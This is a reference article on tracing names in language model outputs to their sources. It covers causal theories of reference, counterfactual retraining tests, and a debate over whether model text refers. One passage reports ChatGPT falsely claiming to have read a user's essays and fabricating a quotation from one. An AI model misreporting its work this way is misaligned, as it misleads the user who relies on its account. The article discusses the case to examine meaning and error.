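# Tracing names in language model outputs to their sources

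## What it means to trace a name to its source

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text full of names of scientists, judges, companies, books and journal articles. Many of the names belong to real people and things, but some do not. In answer to a question about sleep and memory, a model might write, "Dr Elena Vasquez showed in 2019 that short naps improve recall in older adults." A reader can't tell from the sentence whether Dr Vasquez published that finding, is a real researcher who has never studied naps, or doesn't exist. Models tend to give the name Elena Vasquez to people they make up.

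Tracing the name can mean looking for any of three links. The *word link* connects the wording of the name to wherever the model got it. The *bearer link* connects the name to its *bearer*, the person or thing it stands for on this occasion. The *claim link* connects what the sentence states about Dr Vasquez to a source that supports it. This division is specific to this reference and is not standard in philosophy or computer science. It is useful because each link can hold while another fails, so someone who finds one may wrongly think the tracing is complete.

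The words in a name can come from real text even when the name refers to no one. "Elena" and "Vasquez" both appear in many documents, and a model that puts them together has drawn on text about real people, none of whom is the researcher in the sentence. "Elena Vasquez" is therefore a *fabricated name*, meaning a name presented as that of a real person or work in a stated role when no such person or work exists.

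The reverse also happens. Suppose a user pastes in an article signed "E. Vasquez" and asks for a summary, and the model calls the author "Elena Vasquez" when his name is Ernesto. Only the surname came from the article. Yet on any natural reading, the summary is about Ernesto and gets his first name wrong.

If Elena Vasquez is a real sleep researcher whose papers the model encountered in training, but she never ran a study of naps, the word link and the bearer link may both hold while the claim link is missing. A weak claim link can also exist without a bearer. If there is no Dr Vasquez, a hoaxer or another language model may still have put the same sentence about her on a web page. Anyone who searches for support will then find a document that states the claim word for word, even though the person it describes does not exist.

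### How a model produces a name

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, sketch how such networks work in general, using an imaginary credit-scoring program as their example. Simple units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function and passes the result to the next layer. Each connection between units has a weight, which sets how much one unit's output counts in another's input. To train the network, the designers feed in old cases and score each output by how far it is from the answer a human credit assessor gave. The program then shifts its weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process repeats. Cappelen and Dever point out that with different training data, the same starting network could have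 become a program for working out people's favourite films.

In a language model the inputs and outputs are pieces of text. The program cuts text into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words; "Elena" might be one token and "Vasquez" two. Given a run of tokens, the network computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. The system picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "Dr" the probability may spread over hundreds of first names. Once "Elena" is in place, surnames that tend to follow Elena in similar text become more likely. For a name *n* that consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₖ and follows a context *c*, the probability of the whole is a product:

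P(*n* | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₖ | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁)

If a model gives "Elena" a 4% probability after "Dr" and "Vasquez" a 10% probability after "Dr Elena" (the figures are invented), the full name will appear in about one in 250 answers. The procedure doesn't require the model to select a person before generating her name. Whether something like that happens inside the network anyway is an empirical question.

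The weights get most of their values in *pretraining*, in which the network is trained to predict the next token over a very large body of text, such as web pages, books and scientific papers. The error is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. Someone who appears in thousands of documents therefore has many more chances to affect the weights than someone who appears in two. The finished model does not store the documents as readable text, although models do sometimes reproduce passages verbatim. Developers then put the model through *post-training*, which uses chosen examples, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and it can also change how readily the model supplies a name instead of responding that it does not know.

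The model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its *activations*, the vectors of numbers that the network computes at each layer for each token, change from one text to the next. Cappelen and Dever imagine a rejected mortgage applicant who points to one number in the middle of the credit-scoring network, 13,483, and asks what it means. The bank first tells her that the question has no answer. Researchers can now partly interpret the activations of language models, and some methods for detecting fabricated names depend on this.

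The model can also copy a name directly from its context, the text that the network continues. The context includes the user's question, any documents the user pastes in and the results of any search the system runs. If the system retrieved a page, one can open it and look for the name. An answer that uses neither search nor supplied documents is *closed-book*, and it is much harder to trace because the combined effect of a vast number of training documents is spread across billions of weights.

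### The causal theory of names

To tell whether a name in a language model's output refers to anyone, we need an account of what makes a name refer to one person rather than another, not just an explanation of how the model produced the words.

An older family of accounts, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, relies on descriptions. In its later form, a speaker associates a cluster of properties with a name, and the name stands for whichever single thing has most of them, with the important properties counting for more. If no single thing meets this test, the name stands for nothing. To trace Dr Vasquez on this account, one would list what the text states about her and look for somebody who fits.

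Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures he gave at Princeton in 1970, argued that the description theory is fundamentally wrong. His best-known case concerns the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people know at most one thing about Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt actually did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. On the description theory, people who say "Gödel" would then be talking about Schmidt, since Schmidt fits the description. Kripke thinks they would plainly be talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

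Real cases like the one in the story are easy to find. Many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them, but nobody means Dedekind by "Peano". A name can even have a bearer when the speaker's beliefs fit no one. Kripke reports that biblical scholars think Jonah was a real prophet but regard nearly everything in the book about him as legend. Often the speaker's beliefs are too vague to identify anyone. An ordinary person may be able to say only that Richard Feynman is a physicist, which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann, but still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman.

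Kripke concedes that someone who says Gödel used a diagonal argument at a certain step of the proof may be mainly interested in whoever wrote the proof, and may in some sense "refer" to that person. But this does not make the name ambiguous, because the speaker would withdraw the remark on learning that Gödel did not write the proof. Likewise, a reader who meets the citation "Vasquez tested forty volunteers" probably cares about whoever ran the experiment, but that interest does not determine whom "Vasquez" names.

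A safer description, such as "the man to whom people attribute the proof", doesn't help either. If everyone fixed the reference of "Gödel" that way, the account would be circular, because nobody would yet have attributed the proof to anyone. "The man whom Jones calls by that name" avoids the circle only if the speaker knows where the name came from, and speakers can forget. Kripke imagines someone who picked up "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator but believes he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. He still refers to the orator, because reference depends on the chain of communication that actually took place, whatever the speaker thinks it was. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot where it got a name, its answer may not match the actual source.

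In Kripke's alternative, a name begins with a sort of baptism, as when parents name a baby or an astronomer points at a star and names it. Occasionally the namer identifies the thing by a description instead. Urbain Le Verrier (if it was he who named it) used "Neptune" for the planet causing certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets, before anyone had seen it. Other people then pick up the name in conversation and pass it on. Each of them must intend, on learning the name, to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I hear of Napoleon and decide to name my pet aardvark "Napoleon", I have started a new use of the name.

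A *causal-historical chain* is the series of uses that leads from a present use of a name back to the first naming. *Reference borrowing* is using a name to refer to whoever it referred to in the speech or text one got it from. Michael Devitt writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) that borrowers do not have to remember their lenders. The historical connection is enough. This is how a schoolchild who knows almost nothing about Cicero, or is mostly wrong about him, can still talk about him.

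Kripke called this a picture and not a theory, because not every causal chain from a person to a use of a name makes the name refer to that person. A chain may connect children's use of "Santa Claus" with a historical saint, but the children are probably not talking about the saint. Another of his examples fits language models well. A teacher tells her class that George Smith was the first man to square the circle, which is impossible. She wants the children to believe that somebody did it, and she uses the first name that occurs to her. The name comes from her neighbour, George Smith, but she has no thought of telling the class anything about him. Kripke doubts that the children now have a false belief about the neighbour, though he says he is not sure. Had she told them something silly about Newton, they would have had a false belief about Newton, even if they had never heard of him before.

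Some machine-written names seem to resemble "Newton" in this story, and others seem to resemble "George Smith". Philosophers also dispute whether a model's output can borrow reference at all.

### What a single link requires

Kripke said little about the links of his chain. Kamp (2022), in *The links of causal chains*, examines a single link and works out what must be in place at each end. His basic notion is the entity representation, roughly a mental file on some person or thing. The file may be labelled with a name, and it contains anchors, which are records of how the file came to be connected with the thing it represents. Seeing someone across a room produces a perceptual anchor. Hearing or reading about someone produces what Kamp calls a vicarious anchor.

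Kamp gives the example of a woman who tells a man that she has just reread a short story by Gogol. The man has never heard of Gogol. To use the name, the woman must already have a file labelled "Gogol", and the name stands for whatever that file represents. To understand her, the man opens his own "Gogol" file and adds an anchor, which marks the file as standing for whoever she just referred to. The anchor records the act of reference, the speaker or text it came from, the expression used and the new file it belongs to. The two files now form a pair, and Kamp builds his chains out of such pairs. If the man had already known of Gogol, he would have added the anchor to his existing file, strengthening a connection that already existed.

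The listener never needs a description that picks Gogol out. Philosophers have long disputed whether one brief exposure is enough to give him command of the name. Kamp finds it plausible that a student who meets "Lavoisier" once in a chemistry textbook sets up a file immediately, even if she would want to know more before using the name with confidence. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher and Kripke's most influential critic on this subject, also thought names were easy to acquire. Sainsbury (2025) argues that this view is inconsistent with Evans's demanding account of what it takes to think about a particular thing.

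A link requires that the earlier use itself stood for someone, and that something in the receiver ties the new use to that earlier one, not merely to a string of letters. The first requirement, on the speaker's side, is easier to overlook. Kamp notes that an illusion can start a file just as a real perception can. A traveller who sees a mirage has a file with an anchor in it, but the anchor is what Kamp calls "a false witness", and the file represents nothing. If the traveller names the mirage and tells his friends about it, their files will be properly linked to his but will also represent nothing.

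### Names that change bearers and names that have none

If everyone in a chain intends to keep the reference fixed, it ought to stay fixed. Evans showed in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973) that it does not always. "Madagascar" was originally a name, in garbled form, for part of the African mainland; the word probably derives from Mogadishu. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and took it for the name of a great island. He meant to use the name as his informants did, and so did those who took it from him. By Kripke's rough statement of the conditions, then, people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about a stretch of the mainland, and of course they are not. (John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), traces the history and puts the decisive shift in the 16th century, not the 17th.)

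Evans agreed with Kripke that reference has a causal component, but he located it between a thing and the information speakers associate with a name. He proposed that speakers generally use a name to refer to the *dominant source* of that information. The source is the thing whose doings gave rise to the information, whether or not the information is true of it, so Evans's view differs from the view that a name refers to whoever fits the information best. Once sailors had landed on the island and mapmakers had drawn it, practically everything that people associated with "Madagascar" came from the island.

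Dominance is a matter of degree. Evans imagines an impostor taking Napoleon's place. If the switch had happened late in Napoleon's career, historians would still be referring to the original man and would only be mistaken about who fought the last battles. If it had happened when Napoleon was an obscure young officer, the impostor would be the source of nearly everything in the history books about Napoleon, and "Napoleon" would be a name for the impostor.

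Others have tried to deal with the case while keeping more of Kripke's picture. Devitt suggests that a baptism is only the first of many occasions on which people attach a name to its bearer. They do it again whenever they use the name in the bearer's presence, so a name is "multiply" grounded. Enough new groundings in the island can then plausibly outweigh the old ones on the mainland. Burgess explains the difference from the Gödel case by distinguishing *de re* attitudes, which concern a particular thing, from *de dicto* ones, which concern whatever fits some description. The sailors arguably had intentions about that particular island, whereas people who credit Gödel with the theorem have no such attitude toward Schmidt, because they have never heard of him.

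Which of these repairs is best may not matter much for machine-written text, because all of them allow a name to be ambiguous between several candidates. This is common in training data, which can include documents about different people called Elena Vasquez.

Donnellan (1974), in *Speaking of Nothing*, used the historical view to explain chains that lead to no bearer. If the history of a name's uses goes back to something that rules out a bearer, such as a story told to children or an honest mistake, he says that it ends in a *block*. Where people have used a name intending to refer to some individual, the statement that this individual does not exist is true if and only if the history of those uses ends in a block. This rule needs a small amendment for names with more than one history. "Mars does not exist" is true if the use in question goes back to stories about the god of war, and false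 if it goes back to the planet.

One of Donnellan's examples is Jacob Horn, the supposed author of a colonial diary in the Horn Papers, a collection that historians came to regard as largely forged. When talking about fiction, we can say that Snow White existed and that the ghost of Hamlet's father probably did not. Donnellan observes that we can't draw this kind of contrast with Horn, because if he did not exist, there is nothing true to say about what he was like or what he did. A fabricated researcher is like Horn rather than Snow White, because the text presents her as real.

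On the historical view, a name without a bearer does not gain one when something turns up that fits the description. In the 19th century astronomers introduced the name "Vulcan" for a planet inside the orbit of Mercury, which was supposed to explain oddities in Mercury's motion, much as Neptune had explained oddities elsewhere. There was no such planet. But suppose that some small body had been circling there undetected, too light to disturb anything. It would have fitted the words "the planet between the Sun and Mercury", but it would not have been Vulcan, because the astronomers meant to name the cause of the disturbance. In the same way, if a model has made Dr Vasquez up, finding an Elena Vasquez in a university staff directory does not give the name a bearer, even if she happens to have published on naps in 2019. Showing that the sentence came from her takes more evidence than showing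 that she fits it.

### The counterfactual test

A good first question is whether the model would still have written the name if the bearer, or the documents about the bearer, had been absent.

Put in terms of training, let *D* be the model's training data and *D*ᵦ the part of it that concerns a particular person *b*. Train one copy of the model on everything and another on everything except *D*ᵦ, give both the same context *c*, and compare

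P(*n* | *c*) after training on *D* with P(*n* | *c*) after training on *D* without *D*ᵦ.

If the name appears in 30 out of 100 answers from the full model and in one out of 100 from the model trained without the documents about *b*, those documents account for nearly all of the name's appearances. If it appears in four out of 100 from both, the model would have produced the name anyway, and the real Elena Vasquez in the staff directory is not its source. The comparison has to be between probabilities, because answers are drawn at random and any single one could include or omit the name by chance. All the documents about the person also have to be removed together, because when there are a thousand of them, removing any one will change almost nothing.

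We can test the claim in the same way, by keeping the name in place and comparing how likely the statement about naps is to follow it with and without the documents. If it is equally likely either way, the model associates naps with sleep researchers in general, and the claim has no source in anything written about this one.

Removing the bearer and removing the documents usually have the same effect, because without the person nobody would have written about her. Forgeries are the exception. A model that learned the name Jacob Horn from the Horn Papers would stop producing it if the papers were missing from its training data, so the word link is sound. But Horn did not exist, and the papers were written anyway. Anyone who applies only the documentary half of the test will correctly conclude that the name has a source, but may wrongly conclude that it also has a bearer.

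The test can mislead in two further ways. The teacher would probably have picked some other name if she had never had a neighbour called George Smith. Her choice of words depended on him, but if Kripke's hunch is right, she told the class nothing about him. So dependence on a person is not enough for reference to that person. It isn't strictly necessary either, because a second source may have been able to supply the same name. A model might take "Elena Vasquez" from documents about one researcher when it would otherwise have taken the name from documents about a namesake. The comparison would then show no difference, even though the name came from the researcher's documents. In such cases one has to check how the name actually reached the output as well as what would have happened otherwise.

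How easy the test is depends on where the name came from. If the system retrieved a web page, a researcher can delete the page from the context and run the model again several times, which takes a few minutes. For closed-book answers, the test requires retraining the model without a handful of documents. With a large model, this is far too expensive to do for every doubtful name, so researchers mostly have to estimate what retraining would have shown or rely on indirect signs.

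## Whether a model's output inherits reference from its training text

Even if the counterfactual test shows that a model would not have written "Peano" without the training documents about Giuseppe Peano, the name in the output may not refer to him. A name may depend on a person without referring to him, as the teacher's "George Smith" probably did.

Whether a model's output inherits reference from its training text matters for checking facts. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy imagine a machine-written biography of Peano that mixes truth and error. If "Peano" in that text referred to nobody, its sentences would not be true or false of anyone, and we could not say which parts the model got right.

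Most of the philosophers in this debate ask about the words rather than the model. A person who says "Peano" usually has Peano in mind, and referring to him in this way is called *speaker's reference*. The word also has *semantic reference*, meaning that it stands for Peano whatever the speaker is thinking. A model might be incapable of speaker's reference and still produce words that have semantic reference.

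### The history of a word

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that the strings in a language model's training data are more than shapes, because the people who wrote "Peano" were using a name whose history already led back to Peano. This is a reply to the natural objection that a language model's words can't refer to anything. According to that objection, a model that learns only from text has never met Peano or tasted an apple, and the shapes and order of symbols do not determine what they stand for.

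In Mandelkern and Linzen's main example, you are at a picnic and notice that ants have traced a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. He has just come across Peano in a one-sentence article that wrongly credits him with Gödel's result. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is because Luke got the name from a community whose use of it leads back to Peano. Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, since the only thing of substance he believes about Peano is false.

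Now suppose that a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. The argument for reference is then:

1. A use of a name refers to a person if its producer belongs to a speech community whose use of the name leads back to that person. The producer need not know anything true about the person, have met him, or be able to tell him from others.
2. A model trained on text about Peano belongs to such a community.
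3. So "Peano" in the model's output refers to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen defend the claim about communities in general but leave open whether a model belongs to one. They point out, in favour of membership, that chatbots use language in ordinary ways and look much more like Luke than like the ants. Membership might also require drawing the usual inferences, for instance from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but language models are good at learning such connections between words.

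Intentions are a more serious obstacle. The more plausible requirement is that the producer intend, at least implicitly, to use the name for whomever the community uses it for. Requiring an intention to talk about whoever fits one's beliefs would be too strong, because Luke would then be talking about Gödel when he uses "Peano". Small children seem to have the weaker intention without any thoughts about reference or communities. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim that models have it, and only warn against holding a model to a higher standard than a child.

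Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to exchange messages, and one day he writes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Most people would say that he has referred to Peano. That seems right, and it shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human and can presumably form intentions, so his case doesn't help answer the question that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

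Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues against "naïve externalism", his name for the version on which a word's causal history alone fixes its reference. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen never explicitly endorse this version, but he thinks their optimism relies on it.

His objection uses a theory of explanation on which every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". To explain why John contracted paresis rather than José or Maryan, we have to cite something that John had and they lacked, such as untreated syphilis. Ostertag applies the same standard to the word "water". In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Our word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ because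 H₂O figures in the word's history and XYZ does not. By the same standard, though, that history can't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was also there whenever people used the word in the presence of H₂O. Adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists doesn't help much, because chemists also ask for a glass of drinking water, and even in the laboratory the purity they have in mind varies with the experiment.

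Names raise the same problem. The history of "Peano" leads back to Peano, but also to his parents and to the first people who wrote about him. On Kripke's account, people's intentions pick Peano out from everything else in that history. Ostertag accordingly thinks his own use of "Nixon" refers to Nixon because the person he learned it from used it for Nixon and he intends to use it for the same man.

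Applying this to a model weakens the objection, because the people who wrote the training documents had already picked out Peano. Only the intention at the last link is in doubt. Ostertag sees no obstacle in principle to models' words referring if models can have referential intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to earlier use, but he doubts that either condition holds.

### Training in place of an intention

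Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to supply the last link while assuming that models have no mental states at all, which makes his task harder. He asks what purpose Kripke's intention requirement serves.

Koch separates learning a name from using it later. People who already know a name seldom have any intention about its reference when they use it. They just say "Obama". For later uses, he argues, it is enough that the speaker does not intend to depart from earlier usage, and a system without intentions can hardly fail that condition. Learning the name takes more. Something must ensure that the learner will go on using it as others have, or we could not rule out cases like the aardvark called Napoleon. In people, an intention does this. In a model, Koch thinks, the training does it. His argument comes to this:

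1. A name keeps its reference when it passes to a new user if something ensures continuity with earlier use at the time of learning, and if the new user does not later intend to depart from that use.
2. Names in the training text refer, because the people who wrote it belong to chains that lead back to the bearers.
3. Pretraining ensures continuity, because it makes the model use words as the training text uses them.
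4. A model has no intention to depart from earlier use.
5. So names in the model's output refer, and they refer to what they refer to in the training text.

Koch adds that this continuity depends on how developers train their models, since they could in principle build one that deviates from human usage. A model can also pick up a name from a user's message, but most current models do not learn permanently from such messages, so any reference they borrow this way lasts only for that conversation. He believes his conclusion also holds on Evans's and Devitt's versions of the causal theory, although both concern the beliefs or thoughts that speakers associate with a name.

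In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler rejects the claim that pretraining preserves use. He says that a model extracts probabilities of word sequences from its training documents, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in a shelf of philosophy books, and does not process the documents as sentences. The count would be the same whether or not Kant was expressing propositions. So in Wheeler's view, no communication chain runs from the people who wrote the documents to the output.

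This isn't a very good comparison. The count yields a number, not a name, whereas a model that has learned from documents about Kant does write "Kant". Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence about the model's internals. In one reply printed in his appendix, the chatbot attributes its self-descriptions to published documentation, not introspection. Another reply there includes the sentence "The words it generates inherit their referential networks from human sources", which is closer to Koch's view than to Wheeler's.

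Wheeler thinks that a model's output can be true or false because its designers intended it to be. His bank sends automatic messages addressed to "Samuel" to an email account that he shares with his son, who is also called Samuel. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the shared purposes of the bank and its customers determine which Samuel each message refers to. Likewise, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth because someone designed it to. If a cosmic accident produced an exact duplicate of a language model, the duplicate's output would be neither true nor false, because nobody had designed or trained it.

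A chatbot's design is much less specific than that of the bank's system, which has a database record for each Samuel. A chatbot's designers intended its answers to be true and relevant, but they did not intend a given sentence to be about any particular Elena Vasquez. Wheeler partly fills this gap with descriptions. He suggests that a model treats names more or less as John Searle thought people do, so that a name stands for whoever fits enough of the information associated with it. But this brings back the difficulties Kripke found with descriptions, because a made-up name would then refer to any real person who happened to fit.

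Koch's argument also has a weakness. Pretraining rewards likely wording, and the most likely wording after "a 2019 study by Dr" may be a name that no document ever used for a researcher in that role. In that case, the model is continuing a general pattern in the text, not anyone's use of that name. Training can preserve the reference of names the model took from its data, but it doesn't guarantee that a given name is one of them.

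### Derivative reference

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend inheritance by comparing a model to a copying machine. They start from the idea, proposed by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. On this view, which they call *bibliotechnism*, a model passes on what people have written but has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

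If that is right, any reference in a model's output has to come from somewhere else. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has *basic reference* to the poet. Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic reference. The same word on a page from the third printing has *derivative reference*, because it is suitably caused by what the biographer wrote. No one has to supervise the copying. If the page falls into a broken photocopier that is making copies by accident, the copies still refer to Shakespeare.

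Unlike a photocopier, though, a language model writes new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald therefore consider simpler machines, starting with a unigram model, which copies single words at random from its source text. If it copies "Shakespeare", the word refers to Shakespeare. If it then happens to add "was born in 1564", they judge that the whole string means nothing. Each word has the right sort of cause, but the way the source text combines words had no effect on how the model combined these. Models that choose each word based only on the previous one or two are borderline cases.

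The second machine replaces each name in its input sentence with a name drawn at random from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps no one has ever thought it, but it is clearly a meaningful sentence about Obama. The name comes from the machine's data, and the rest of the sentence comes from the input. Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence is meaningful as a whole because the machine is *causally sensitive* to the structure of its input and reliably passes it on. As a rough check for such sensitivity, they suggest asking whether the machine reliably produces text with a certain feature when given text that has it, and text without the feature when given text that lacks it.

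They ask next what feature a language model would have to pass on. Good grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. They settle on intelligibility, which they don't define beyond giving clear cases. The argument is then:

1. A word refers derivatively if it has a suitable causal connection to an earlier use that refers, whether or not anyone intended the copying.
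2. Words in a model's output have such a connection to words in its training text.
3. A new sentence made of such words is meaningful if the process that put it together is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of the training text.
4. Large language models are sensitive in this way.
5. So their new sentences are derivatively meaningful, and the names in them refer.

The claim about sensitivity is hard to deny, though its support is informal. Models overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, and Lederman and Mahowald find it extremely plausible that a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. The claim about words is more doubtful. A unigram model copies one particular inscription, so we can say which original the copy came from. A large language model writes "Shakespeare" using weights that a great many inscriptions helped to set, so we can't single out one as the original.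 This hardly matters if nearly all of them concern the poet, but it does matter if they concern several namesakes, or if the model has taken a first name from one set of documents and a surname from another.

Baggio and Murphy object that a model does not even process words. The program that prepares text for some versions of GPT cuts "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that such fragments have the sort of history that externalists talk about. Lederman and Mahowald can answer this objection. A photocopier responds to patterns of ink, but it still prints copies of words, because it reliably prints words when given words. The same should hold for a model that works with fragments, if it reliably produces whole names when its training text contained them.

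### Whether words need an intention behind them

These arguments all assume that the producer of a word needs no intention of its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that what an expression means on a given occasion depends on certain intentions of the speaker, that models have no such intentions, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing.

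Most of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples involve ambiguity. In one, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to mean the sports equipment. If her listeners' interpretation determined what she said, she would have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to think that she said something false, and they conclude that her intention determines what "bat" means here. They argue similarly about pronouns and words like "tall", which means something different when applied to a five-year-old than when applied to an adult.

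They also give a more general argument, which applies even to words that are not ambiguous or context-dependent. A string of letters has no meaning by itself and could belong to any of infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give it a meaning, but conventions vary, and something must determine which of them apply. In Canadian English, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear, while in British English it may be about a car. They think only the speaker's intention can determine which kind of English she is speaking.

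There is a reply in one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own cases, in which Sita overhears the remark about the bat and passes it on without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They accept that her report means whatever the first speaker meant. They regard such cases as rare among people, and they reject the externalist proposal that deference could replace intentions in a model. But if Koch or Lederman and Mahowald are right, a model normally passes words on in this way. Its output could then mean what the source text meant without the model intending anything, as a photocopy of a letter means what the letter meant.

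The argument from ambiguity is stronger when the output has several sources. If documents about two researchers called Elena Vasquez both helped to produce a sentence, and the context favours neither researcher, there may be no fact about which one the sentence names. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its words badly indeterminate, though they think human speech has the same problem on a smaller scale. This indeterminacy limits inheritance, but it is far from showing that all outputs are meaningless.

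Baggio and Murphy also criticise the externalists, but as internalists, who explain meaning through the speaker's mind rather than through links between words and things. They first point out that nearly all the externalist examples are proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "water". The history of "democracy" does not lead back to any object, and it is hard to say what "here" would refer to in the output of a model that isn't anywhere. This objection is fair, but it hardly affects an inquiry into names.

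Their deeper objection is that people, rather than words, refer, and that people can do so only because their minds connect language with the world. Even if a causal theory is true of some names, facts about speakers' mental states make it true. Models lack the necessary mental structures, so neither they nor their words can refer. Baggio and Murphy still want to call machine-written sentences true or false, so they offer a substitute for reference. A model's summary of papers on electrons can be *about* electrons, meaning that it has the subject matter the same sentences would have had if a person had written them.

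Imagining a human author serves many of the same purposes as reference when we trace a name. If a sentence about Peano credits him with Gödel's theorem, it is wrong, and we can check it against sources on Peano. But we first have to decide whom the sentence is about, and when several people share a name, imagining an author doesn't tell us which of them the author would have meant.

In the most recent contribution to the debate, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) defend the ordinary view with fewer assumptions. They argue that being meaningful is "a low bar". People sometimes produce words that differ from what they have in mind, and those words still have their usual meaning. Stone and Stojnić explain this by the social conventions and largely mechanical processing behind human speech, and they hold that the same theory already covers chatbots.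 They therefore disagree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye. They also disagree with Cappelen and Dever (2025), who defend the view that machine text is meaningful by proposing to rebuild the philosophy of language so that it no longer centres on human speakers.

Stone and Stojnić's main example is a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. The chatbot praised essays that it had not retrieved. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it claimed to have read every word and cited a memorable phrase about Instagram. Guinzburg replied that the lines it quoted were not in the piece. Stone and Stojnić observe that her complaint makes sense only if the chatbot's sentences had their ordinary meaning. To call a quotation fabricated, we have to take the text as a claim about a particular essay.

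This shows how much we rely on treating a chatbot's output as meaningful when we correct it, but doesn't prove that it is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the output seems meaningful, and even that people can gain knowledge from it. A sceptic could say that Guinzburg was correcting what the words would have meant if a person had written them.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder case against their own account of derivative reference. In what they call the *novel reference problem*, a model seems to use a new name for a particular thing, so the name can't get its reference from any earlier use.

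In a guessing game, GPT-4 was prompted to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name without ever revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and defending the third estate, and played a critical role in the French Revolution. Starlight grew increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died after an arrest during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and it is just as plausible that no training document uses it for him. If none does, GPT-4 can't have copied the name from an earlier use.

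The bearer link seems to hold even though no source used the name for the bearer. If we removed every document about Robespierre from the training data, the model could still produce the words "Marion Starlight", but the facts that go with them would disappear.

Evans's theory suggests a solution that Lederman and Mahowald do not discuss. Practically all the information attached to "Marion Starlight" comes from Robespierre, so he is the name's dominant source. If, as Koch thinks, the idea of a dominant source does not depend on a speaker's beliefs, the name may get its reference from the training text through the facts in that text rather than its wording.

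Their second case rules out this reply. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it, and then describes the picture using those names. Neither the names nor the parts existed before the model produced them, so no document in the training data contains information about them.

Lederman and Mahowald treat both cases as illustrations. They print one successful answer to the guessing game and don't report how often models succeed. For the picture task, they cite related abilities that others have found in models and say that much more work is needed to establish how reliable the behaviour is. They then assume success to see what would follow.

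If the new names refer and models are mere cultural technologies, human intentions must supply the reference at some other point, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities for where this happens.

The people who rate a model's answers in post-training might pass on a standard that ties its words to the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold a view of this kind about reference in general. But models without this training also produce text that seems meaningful. Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that these models could play the guessing game well enough that there would be an equally good case that their made-up names refer.

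Perhaps the creators' intentions are enough to make a model's words refer. A very precise thermometer can show a temperature that no one has ever thought about, and its reading still stands for that temperature because its makers intended every reading to do so. The creators of a language model might have had a similarly general intention about its words. This is close to Wheeler's view. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build effectively the same model for different purposes, one as a chatbot and the other to measure the probabilities of sentences for use in another program. It would be odd if only the chatbot's "Marion Starlight" referred to anyone. The objection has some force, but a defender of Wheeler could accept the odd result, since we sometimes treat identical marks differently because of what they are for.

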